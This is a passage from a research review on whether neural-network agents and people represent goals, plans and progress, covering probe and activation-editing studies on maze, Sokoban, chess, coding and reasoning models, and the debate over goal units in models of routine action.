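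Decoding the map from the model's activations was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. Accuracy for the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The activations from before reasoning were better for decoding sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder recovered only 7% of five-move sequences exactly. Random guessing would recover 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because real routes often contain several moves in the same direction. A larger decoder did not do consistently better, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze itself.

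Finally, the researchers tried activation patching on pairs of small grids that differed in where the goal or the agent was, so that no move was best in both. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But this replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those points, much like showing it the other grid, so it does not isolate a state that represents the goal.

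### Looking ahead in coding agents

Coding agents offer a more realistic kind of progress. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 programming tasks from two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. In a typical run, the agent spends about 50 steps reading files, editing code and running tests. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke any test that had passed before. They used each result to label the steps until the next edit.

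The researchers split the data by task, so no task appeared in both training and testing. Linear probes predicting whether the program passed all its tests reached an AUC of 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna, compared with 0.50 for shuffled labels. The probes worked best in the middle layers and kept most of their accuracy when moved from one benchmark to the other. The exception was whether the program parsed, which was hard to predict on the benchmark where over 92% of programs parsed.

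Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label the program would have k steps later. On SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in several programming languages, the probes' AUC for full correctness with Laguna fell from about 0.82 for the present program to 0.65 for the program 25 steps later. On SWE-Bench-Verified it fell from 0.77 to 0.55. They call this a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps and suggest that the agent has some idea of programs it has not yet written.

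There is a simpler explanation, which is that the label often stays the same. Laguna's median number of edits per run was two on Verified and four on Pro, so a program that is correct now will often still be correct 25 steps later. Suppose a probe has an AUC of A for the present program and knows nothing else about the future. Let a be the share of later-correct programs that are already correct now, and b the share of later-incorrect programs that are correct now. The probe's AUC for the later program is

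0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

On Pro, with A = 0.82, an AUC of 0.65 requires a − b to be about 0.47. The difference would be that large if half of the later-correct programs were already correct and agents rarely broke a correct program. On Verified, a difference of about 0.19 is enough. Both values are plausible, but checking them requires the original data.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation, and splitting by task does not rule it out, because a probe can learn what easy problems look like and recognise new ones. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 60% chance of a correct program, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. A probe that detects only whether a task is easy or hard would have an AUC of 0.60 at any number of steps ahead. The results on Pro flatten out at about this level from 25 to 50 steps ahead. This is consistent with the probe detecting difficulty, which stays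 the same throughout a task, whereas foresight about particular edits should fade with distance. Silva and colleagues cite work in which a probe predicted from a question alone whether a language model would answer it correctly.

They report no control for either explanation, but they could run both controls with their data. They could test the probes only where the label changes between the current step and the later one. They could also compare runs on the same task, of which there are up to ten, and check whether the probe ranks the successful runs above the failed ones before the decisive edit. The probe could not separate those runs by task difficulty, because they share a task.

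Even the result for the present program may partly reflect what the agent has read. After an agent runs its own tests, the output is in its context, and a line reporting three failures is strong evidence that the program is wrong. Encoding that evidence is useful, but it is different from working out from the code whether the program is right. Silva and colleagues say that their probes do not show whether the agent uses any of this information.

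### Counting tokens and foreseeing answers

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and unlike π0.5, they have information about how much they have already written. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025, revised 2026) divided these texts into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. They used about 25,000 mathematics questions and three small models. The best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

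On texts longer than any in the training data, accuracy dropped to between 13% and 25%. A probe that only counts tokens would show a similar drop. If most training texts end after about 8,000 tokens, it will place token 8,000 near the end of a 20,000-token text, when that token is only 40% of the way through.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared the probes with simple formulas that divide the current position by an average length. On texts of up to 16,000 tokens from the model DeepScaleR-1.5B, the best of six probes had an average error of 15.7 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for a formula using the average length for each set of problems. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 19.2 and 23.7. The activations therefore seem to add some information beyond position and average length, but the formula achieves most of the accuracy without them. The researchers warn that their labels may partly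 reflect position and expected length.

The researchers also trained the models to print a progress estimate as they reasoned. The best version, based on Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16 percentage points in mathematics and did better overall than the formulas, though the formulas were often better on a set of logic puzzles. Chance accounts for only part of the errors, because when the researchers restarted Qwen3-4B eight times from the same point, the share of the text already written differed from its average by less than 3 percentage points.

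In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer, its coming words and the total length of its reasoning from its activations at each point, across twelve kinds of task. In one task, the model had to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Accuracy in predicting the answer stayed at about 50%, or chance, while the model counted, and rose above 90% only after the last digit. In a task about whether two points in a network are connected, the answer became predictable only once the model had traced the whole path. On easier questions, the activations contained an early hint of the answer, which Xu and colleagues interpret as rough pattern-matching and not a plan.

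In their presentation, Xu and colleagues also conclude that models do not track the length of their reasoning precisely, and that apparent successes may come from task-specific shortcuts. This fits Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' result, since a probe can place a token in the right tenth of the text a third of the time without a precise estimate of where the text ends. The digit task also shows that a model can make progress on a task without being able to foresee the answer. A model that has counted 30 of 40 digits is three quarters of the way through, but nothing it has computed determines whether the total will be even.

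The contrast with the coding agents is more puzzling, because a probe there seemed to predict the outcome 25 steps ahead, with many tokens in each step. This may be because hard programming problems are more likely to end in failure, so a probe could predict the outcome from difficulty alone. Hard and easy lists of digits are equally likely to have an even count, so difficulty doesn't help predict the answer. Probes seem to predict the outcome only at the last step when difficulty doesn't help, which is a further reason to doubt that the coding probes were detecting the agent's plans.

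### When the probe does the arithmetic

Neither elapsed time nor the visible scene alone explains all of these results. Probes find some information about progress both in π0.5, which receives images of the scene but no measure of elapsed time, and in a reasoning model, which has a measure of elapsed time but no images. This is unsurprising, because almost any system that processes its surroundings or its own past in detail will encode something that changes as a task advances.

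Even a linear probe can compute progress from quantities that the network never combines. In the corridor, suppose a network encodes the agent's position p in one activation and the goal's position g in another. Without slips, the number of steps left is g − p. A probe with a weight of 1 on g and −1 on p computes this exactly, even if the network never subtracts p from g. The shuffled-label control does not detect that the probe is doing the subtraction, and moving the goal doesn't either, because the probe's answer stays correct. Such a network would pass the test of strong decodability for progress while encoding only the two positions.

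The most useful experiment for π0.5 would be the push from the beginning of the report, in which the robot's block is moved back to its starting place halfway through a run to see whether the probe's reading rises. None of these studies tried this. The reading probably would rise, since π0.5 has no memory of earlier steps, but this would show only that the scene had returned to an earlier stage. A policy with memory would be a better subject, because after the push a reading based on elapsed time would keep falling, while one based on remaining work would rise.

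The grid world with the useless key offers a more direct test for goals. The probe there learned to find the square marked as the goal, which the model has to perceive in any case. Researchers could apply the same probe to runs where the model walks to the key. If the probe still picks out the official goal, it is detecting the goal given in the prompt. If it picks out the key in those runs, but not in runs on the same grid where the model walks past the key, the activations contain information about where the agent is going.

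## Altering goals and plans inside a network

A probe can subtract the agent's position from the goal's position even if the network never does. Experimenters can find out what the network does with such information by changing it and continuing the run. If we change only the goal position represented inside the corridor network and the agent turns round, the network was using that position to choose its moves.

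Some edits destroy information, by setting activations to zero or copying them from another run. If the agent then fails, it may have needed that information. But damage to many parts of a network can make an agent fail, so experimenters have to compare the edit with equal damage elsewhere. Other edits write in a particular new value, and the experimenter predicts the new behaviour beforehand. Success is then harder to explain as an accident, because arbitrary damage is unlikely to make the agent walk to the square the experimenter chose. Even a successful edit may put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, in which case we learn how to control the network but not how it normally works.

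### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the agent that often went to the top right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. Its network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and its activations form a stack of maps of the maze, called channels. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, and 11 of these channels have high values where the cheese is.

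The researchers replaced the contents of these 11 channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a chosen fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% measures how much the replacement disturbs the network for reasons unrelated to the cheese's position.

They then set one activation out of 32,768 to 5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. This control is far from complete, since at 0.695 per move the agent would take a particular ten-move path only about 3% of the time. Placing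 real cheese on the target square worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside these channels.

The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations may only represent where the cheese is. The unedited agent can see the cheese in every maze, yet it goes to the corner in some of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored the new location, much as it ignores real cheese there. The channels therefore seem to record the cheese's position, while something else determines whether the agent goes to it. Editing them is like giving a lamp-chasing machine a false reading from its light sensor, which would also change where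 it goes.

Heist, a related game, is closer to the two-tray test because it has several targets. The agent must normally collect a blue key, then a green key, then a red key, and finally a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network on this game, removed the locks, and put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time, although the maze looked the same.

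The edit may have changed the goal only indirectly, by changing the network's record of progress through the game. Regions around uncollected objects have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects. Adding a constant therefore makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next. This explanation does not account for why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time. A less artificial edit set the activations in chosen regions to zero, a value they often have anyway. The agent then avoided those regions, whichever object was there. Most of these results come from one saved version of one network, so the details may not generalise.

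### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. The agent has no separate model of the game. Its network has three memory layers and runs through them three times before each move.

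The researchers guessed that the network stores two facts about each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Linear probes given only the 32 activations at a square predicted both facts far better than probes on the raw board.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and the network replaces some that turn out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched what it later did more closely.

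To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route in both. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

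| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes succeeded too, perhaps because anything that stops the agent from taking the short route leaves it with the long one. The probe's vectors were much more reliable, and they specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. When the route is for a box, this includes walking round to the correct side before each push. The main limitation is that the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so they were continually blocking the short route.

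Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. They found that individual channels stand for directions: a high value at a square in a "box down" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move down. The network has 59 channels that carry routes. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

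The network's weights show how it constructs a route:

1. Filters that read the board start short segments at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other filters extend each segment by a square at a time. Those that go straight on are stronger than those that turn, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls produce negative values, which stop a segment and then spread back along it, erasing the dead end.
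4. Where two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the weights. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the extending filters by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level.

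This is strong evidence for a plan, but the plan doesn't require a goal stored separately from the view, since the targets are on the board. The network also doesn't need a monitor to change its plan. It keeps revising its routes against the current board, so a new wall can erase a route even if nothing compares actual progress with expected progress. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network's critic counts the squares on the planned routes. That count would measure progress, but they did not test the idea, and the agent could act without its critic.

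### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which rates every legal move in a position in one pass. They wanted to know whether that pass involves computing later moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

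The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that affected the strong network's choice much more than the weak one's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Doing this at the tenth layer for the square where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, this later move or the change to the board, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

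They also found a component that passes information from this square back to the square where the first piece lands. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the present one, at least in puzzles that require it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network processes information about alternative lines of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

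However, a network can work out a good plan and then not follow it, so finding the plan does not show that the agent will carry it out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would choose at each point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The earlier experiments gave similar, somewhat weaker results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. Late layers favoured safer moves, but 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When steered away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

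### Subgoals that nobody labelled

The chess network always plays to win, so it does not need to store which goal it is pursuing. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose goals varied. The agents visited coloured places in various orders, either in a grid world or as simulated four-legged robots. The researchers trained networks on recordings of these agents to predict each agent's next action and observation from what it had seen and done so far. The recordings included no rewards or task descriptions.

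In the grid world, linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, with more confidence as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. This makes sense, because a network that knows where an agent is heading can predict its next step better. To find out whether the subgoal could also guide behaviour, the researchers let the network's predictions serve as actions and added a controller for each subgoal. The controller changes the activations e at one layer by

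e ← e + U · e

where U is a matrix of trained numbers. Suppose one activation is 0.9 because the network expects the agent to go to red, and another is 0.1 for blue. A matrix that moves everything from the first to the second produces 0 and 1, and would turn any other mixture into "blue" as well.

The researchers kept the original network fixed and trained the controllers on further recordings with labelled subgoals. They then switched the controllers on in new orders and in longer sequences than in training, and the agents completed most of these tasks. A controller for "blue" changed which place the network steered towards, but the network still had to steer round walls from its current position. Because the layouts varied, replaying a fixed route would not have worked.

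These results nearly meet the definition of an explicit goal representation, since one internal change redirects the agent to a chosen place in varied scenes. But training a controller to produce the right behaviour could add a signal that the network would not otherwise use. A more direct test would copy the activations from a run where the agent is going to red into a run in the same scene where it is going to blue.

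A second network, trained without subgoal labels, learned to select controllers and time the switches between them. It kept one controller active for many steps and then changed to another. This is useful evidence that the original network's activations indicate when a subgoal is complete, but the switching mechanism was added to that network, like the stall detector for π0.5.

### Hurrying a reasoning model

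Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained a linear probe on a reasoning model's last layer of activations to predict how far the model was through its reasoning, from 0 to 1. While the model was writing, they shifted those activations along the probe's weights to raise the probe's estimate. Larger shifts made the reasoning shorter. On a set of mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens, the shift raised the number that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved from 36 to 100. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it raised the number only from 278 to 284, whereas asking the model to be brief raised it to 316.

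The shift did not always help. When asked to be brief, a smaller model, based on Llama, gave 172 answers within 2,048 tokens, and 153 of them were correct. Adding the shift raised the number of answers to 192 but lowered the number correct to 142, so wrong answers rose from 19 to 50.

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the progress signal actively controls the model's reasoning. This is doubtful because they edited the activations after the last layer, where the only remaining step is to score each possible next token, essentially by a weighted sum of the activations. The edit therefore adds nearly the same bonus or penalty to a given token at every step. If it favours words that usually come near the end of an argument, or penalises "wait", the reasoning will get shorter whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress. The researchers found that certain words tend to move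 the probe's estimate up or down. They could test whether the bonuses and penalties explain the shorter reasoning by adding them directly to the token scores, or by making the edit several layers earlier, where later layers could still process the change.

Other directions also change the length of reasoning. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a vector, built by contrasting long and short reasoning, that lengthens or shortens a similar model's text. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* uses a vector to switch between slow and fast thinking. A change in length is therefore not specific to altering a progress measure. A more specific prediction is that a model whose progress measure is set to 90% would start to check its result and write up the answer, as it does when it really is 90% finished.

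The null result for π0.5 doesn't contradict the result from Eisenstadt and colleagues, who shifted activations where nothing could correct the shift and repeated it at every token. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's activations at the first layer, so every later layer could correct them using the rest of the input.

### When an edit has no effect

The simplest explanation for a failed edit is that the network does not use the information. The successful experiments suggest several others.

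The network may store the information in more than one place. Suppose it keeps four copies of the number of steps left and averages them. Changing one copy from 8 to 0 lowers the average only from 8 to 6, which may not be enough to change the action. The maze network had at least 11 copies of the cheese's position. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying a single layer never changed the move, perhaps because later layers could still read the original grid from its text.

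The edit may also be at the wrong layer. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode subgoals up to the last layer, but their controllers worked best near the middle. By the last layers, the network has probably mostly turned the subgoal into a particular movement, so inserting a new subgoal there has little effect.

A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to what to change. Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the agent's next move in 53.2% of attempts by editing its movement channels directly, compared with 20.7% using a probe for the same movements. The probe had given weight to channels that only correlate with the relevant ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in a robot policy. Shifting activations along the probe's direction achieved at most three quarters of the intended effect, while shifts that accounted for how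 the policy converts activations into actions worked in every state tested.

Finally, the edited activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. The edit may then have no effect or cause erratic behavior, and we would learn little from either result about how the network ordinarily works.

An experimenter needs a real change with a known effect to separate these explanations. Suppose a robot with memory has to carry a block to a tray and back three times. The scene looks the same at the start of every round, so the robot can tell the first round from the third only by using its memory. The experimenter first replaces the robot's entire memory at the start of round one with its memory from the start of round three. If the robot then stops after one round, its memory contains a count that the robot uses. Next, the experimenter changes only the part of memory from which a probe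 reads the count, one layer at a time, and tracks the probe's readings at later layers and steps.

| What happens after the smaller edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Later readings return to the old count, but changing every copy at once works | The count is stored redundantly |
| The edit works, but only at certain other layers | The first edit was at the wrong layer |
| The robot behaves erratically, as it does after random edits of the same size | The edited state is unnatural |
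| Later readings keep the new count and the robot ignores it at every layer, though swapping the whole memory works | The robot uses something other than what the probe reads |

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a useful way to isolate the effect of an instruction on a robot's actions. The method records a policy's inputs throughout a successful run, then recalculates the actions at each point under a different instruction, keeping the images, memory and random noise the same. The robot never carries out the recalculated actions, so small differences can't build up into different scenes. The method also reads each layer through the policy's own output stage instead of a separate probe, much as Sandmann and colleagues did in chess. This could show at which layer a new instruction stops making a difference, and therefore where an edit is worth trying.

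### Which agents use goals, plans or progress

The evidence is strongest for plans. The Sokoban agents build routes and follow them, and changing a route changes what they do. The chess network uses later moves to choose its first one, although its plans don't always determine its move. The sequence models come closest to having explicit goals, although their controllers needed training. The maze agent uses the location of an object that attracts it, which is weaker evidence of a goal. The most suggestive evidence for progress tracking comes from the Heist agent, because making the game look more advanced changed its target, but the edit was crude. None of these experiments found a monitor that compares actual with expected progress.

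All these tasks give a network some reason to look ahead or keep track of a target. In Sokoban, a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and the agent had never seen the levels before. The chess puzzles were ones a weaker network could not solve. The coloured places came in varying orders, and an observer could predict the next action well only by inferring the current destination. A robot that always finds the same fruit in the same position has much less need to look ahead or track a target. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. One way to find out would be to train identical robot policies on fixed and varied targets, then make the same edits to both.

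## Evidence from routine action in people and animals

You can make coffee in your own kitchen without looking ahead much, because the cup and the sugar are always in the same place. Many psychologists still think a goal guides the routine. *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes* (Badre and Desrochers, 2019) describes people as keeping the overall goal of making coffee in mind while they set and complete subgoals such as grinding the beans.

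The argument goes back to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who pointed out in 1951 that the same action can be followed by different actions. After stirring the cup, for example, we may reach for the cream or start drinking. The last action doesn't determine the next one, so we need some record of where we are in the sequence. As in the T-maze, the agent needs memory, but the memory might not have to include a goal. The closest thing to a controlled test of whether it does is a 2004 simulation of an agent making coffee.

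### Making coffee without goal units

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a small recurrent network to make coffee and tea. At each step, the network receives the features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, such as an untorn foil packet. It then selects one of 19 actions. Some of these change the kitchen, such as pouring, and others shift the network's gaze, such as looking at the spoon. Between input and output are 50 hidden units. Their activations h depend on the current input x and on their own values one step earlier:

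h(t) = σ(W · x(t) + V · h(t−1))

Here W and V are learned weights, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The designers gave the network no unit for a goal or a subtask.

Making coffee takes 37 steps in four subtasks: adding coffee grounds, adding sugar, adding cream and drinking. The sugar can come from a bowl or a packet, and can be added before or after the cream. Making tea takes 20 steps and involves no cream. Botvinick and Plaut showed the network correct sequences and adjusted its weights when it predicted the wrong next action. They also gave it 267 single-step examples of what someone might plausibly do in each possible situation. In half of the training sequences, an extra input identified the drink, but only at the first step.

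They then let the network act by itself in a simulated kitchen, and it made no mistakes in 300 runs. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. The kitchen looked the same at the start of every run, so the choice of drink depended on the random activations in the hidden layer.

The hidden layer has to track information missing from the network's current input. The liquid is brown in both drinks, so adding sugar to tea looks the same as adding sugar to black coffee. The activations at each step of adding sugar are similar in the two tasks but not identical, and the difference determines whether the network goes on to add cream. Sugar is also invisible once it is in the cup, but the network's activations while it adds cream differ slightly according to whether it has already added sugar. The same 50 units therefore encode the current step, the drink and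 the steps already taken.

This also helps with tasks that overlap. In a second experiment, the network simulated a waiter serving three regular customers, who took no sugar, one spoonful or two. A designer who builds a hierarchy of units has to decide whether adding sugar is one routine or several. The network learned to perform all three versions without error, using similar activations for the steps the versions shared.

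### Slips and brain damage

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the hidden activations after every step. With a little noise, the network's mistakes resembled the slips distracted people make. It usually carried out a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong moment. For example, it might add sugar twice, leave out the cream, or add cream to tea. Most of these slips came where one subtask ended and another began.

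The cause of a slip often came several steps earlier. When the network added sugar a second time, its activations had gradually drifted from the pattern for "sugar added" to the pattern for "no sugar yet" while it was adding cream. The drift had no visible effect until the network had to choose between adding sugar and drinking, because the steps for adding cream are the same either way.

The two patterns are most alike in the middle of a subtask, so noise there causes the most errors. Suppose the patterns are 1 unit apart at the end of a subtask but only 0.4 apart in the middle. A random shift of 0.3 towards the wrong pattern passes the halfway point between them in the middle of the subtask, but not at the end. In the simulation, a burst of noise in the middle of adding cream caused many errors at the next transition, whereas an equal burst at the end caused none.

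Botvinick and Plaut predicted that people would show the same effect. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee. Interruptions in the middle of a subtask led to more slips than interruptions at its end. This is good evidence for the model, because one might have expected a distraction just before a decision to do the most harm.

The model also reproduces people's tendency to slip from a less familiar task into a more familiar one. The odds that the network would put cream in tea were 0.02 when training included five times as much tea as coffee, 0.07 when it included equal amounts, and 0.15 when it included five times as much coffee as tea.

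With more noise, the network behaved more like people with action disorganisation syndrome, a difficulty with everyday sequences of actions after brain damage. It began to abandon subtasks halfway through, and at the highest noise levels it often just picked objects up and put them down. As its errors became more frequent, a larger share of them were omissions, which is also the pattern across patients. But at a moderate noise level, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, whereas studies of patients typically find 30% to 40%. Omissions make up most of the errors only in the most impaired patients.

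How the network recovers from mistakes is more relevant to the question of goals. It usually returned to a familiar sequence, although it had seen only correct sequences in training. In one run, it opened the sugar bowl, skipped straight to stirring, then added the cream, drank the coffee and reported that it was done. It resumed the routine without going back to add the sugar. Someone who wanted sweet coffee might make the same mistake, but would probably notice at the first sip.

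### The dispute over goals

The main competing model, which Cooper and Shallice published in 2000, has a hierarchy of units called schemas, with "make coffee" at the top and single actions such as "pick up" at the bottom. Goal units control how much activation passes from one level to the next.

Botvinick and Plaut objected that such models assume much of what they are meant to explain. In Cooper and Shallice's model, a high-level schema stays active until its subgoals are complete, but the model has no mechanism for detecting when they are. In this report's terms, it assumes a monitor without explaining how one works.

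In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice replied with further simulations and argued that the network account has theoretical and empirical problems. They described Botvinick and Plaut as treating goals and schemas in routine behaviour as "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products that cause nothing. They concluded that explicit goals and schemas, organised in a hierarchy, do play a causal role. Botvinick and Plaut answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that this critique had mistaken superficial details of their simulation for fundamental features of their theory.

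The case that people represent goals rests on their flexibility. They switch between methods that have the same result, check whether their actions have worked, and find ways round unexpected obstacles. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the 2004 network can't account for this flexibility and that it learns in an implausible way, by copying correct sequences. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted a routine quite readily when circumstances changed. Their choices also depended on more than how often steps had occurred together.

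The table compares the two original models. The first two rows rely on Botvinick and Plaut's assessment of their rivals.

| What people do | Network without goal units | Hierarchy with goal units |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a whole subtask after doing something else | Happens when noise is added | Did not happen without an extra mechanism |
| Omit a larger share of steps as impairment gets worse | Happens when noise is added | Did not happen |
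| Switch between methods with the same result | Learned from examples of both methods | Both methods serve the same goal |
| Continue until a subtask is complete | Learned from complete sequences | Assumed by the designers |
| Adapt a routine to new circumstances | Disputed | Can keep the goal and change the method |

Some apparently goal-directed behaviour doesn't show whether an agent represents its goal. Botvinick and Plaut point out that their network keeps sipping until the cup is empty. The network could be checking whether the cup is empty, or it could have simply learned to sip twice, since two sips always emptied the cup in training. Testing it with a cup that takes more than two sips to empty would help distinguish these explanations.

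Suppose someone else pours in the cream while the network is adding sugar. A person would see that the coffee was already light brown and leave out the cream. The network might do the same without any goal, because cream came before sugar in half of its coffee training sequences. In those sequences, the cup was light brown while the network added sugar, and the next subtask was drinking. A fair test of flexibility needs a change that creates a situation unlike any in training.

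The network's hidden layer may also contain more of a goal than the debate suggests. In one analysis, Botvinick and Plaut kept the input fixed at the end of adding sugar to tea, and gradually changed the hidden activations from the tea pattern to the coffee pattern. The network's preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking at the cream carton. Later experiments altered activations in game-playing networks in much the same way. The hidden activations therefore differ between the two drinks and affect the network's next action, even when the input is the same.

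That comes close to an explicit goal representation, but the network might use unrelated codes for the drink at different steps. An experimenter could take the difference between the tea and coffee patterns at one step, add it at another step, and see whether the network switches drinks. If it did, the network would have a reusable code for the drink, even though nobody gave it a goal unit.

Botvinick and Plaut doubted that all routine behaviour depends on explicit goals, but they did not deny that people sometimes use them. They thought that planning would need additions to the network, such as a forward model. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) combines the two approaches by adding goal units to a recurrent network. In this account, intentional control, the order of steps learned in training and the objects in view all influence each action, and the need for intentional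 control appears to fall with practice.

The dispute is therefore partly about when goals are needed. A person making coffee for the first time may depend on a goal at every step, but a year later may need it only when something disrupts the routine, such as running out of milk. A similar change may have occurred in the rats whose lever-pressing stopped responding to devaluation after long training. It is harder to tell whether an explicit goal is still active during a well-practised routine that goes smoothly, because both kinds of model can produce the same sequence of actions.

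### Skill without a picture of the end

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people often act without representing their goal. He drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of looking at a painting in a gallery. If we stand too close or too far away, we feel a slight tension and move until it eases. We don't first work out the best distance and then compare our position with it. Dreyfus thought that much of a tennis player's skill was like this. The player senses a deviation and moves in a way that reduces it, without having to know what the best position would be.

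An obvious objection is that a deviation must be from something. If standing two metres away feels too close, it must be too close by some standard, which the objector takes to be a represented goal.

The two controllers that kept a quantity at 10, one with a stored target and the other with a table of corrections, show that this objection is only partly right. Both had a standard, since each stopped correcting at 10, but the second had no separate state for it. Dreyfus can therefore accept that skilled action has a standard and still deny that the player represents it, because the standard may exist only in the player's learned responses.

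Dreyfus's account has more difficulty when the same situation allows two goals. Suppose a coach tells a player before a point to hit the next short ball to the left, or to the right. When the ball arrives, the court looks the same in either case, but the shot that feels right depends on the instruction. Something in the player must have kept that instruction, just as the coffee network had to keep the name of the drink after the first step. Dreyfus might reply that the instruction changes how the whole situation strikes the player. That may describe the experience well, but something inside the player must still differ between the two cases to determine which way the ball goes.

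His evidence also comes mainly from how skilled action feels. A player who isn't aware of any goal could still have neurons that represent one, or neurons that track how far the action has progressed.

### Neurons that follow progress

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, looked for such neurons in mice. The mice searched for water in a maze of nine places arranged in a three-by-three grid. Water was available at four of these places in a fixed order, and after the fourth the sequence started again. When the researchers moved the rewards, the mice had to learn the new locations, but the four-part loop stayed the same. Experienced mice learned this loop. On the first round of a new task, they went straight from the fourth reward back to the first more often than expected by chance, although they had never made that trip in that task.

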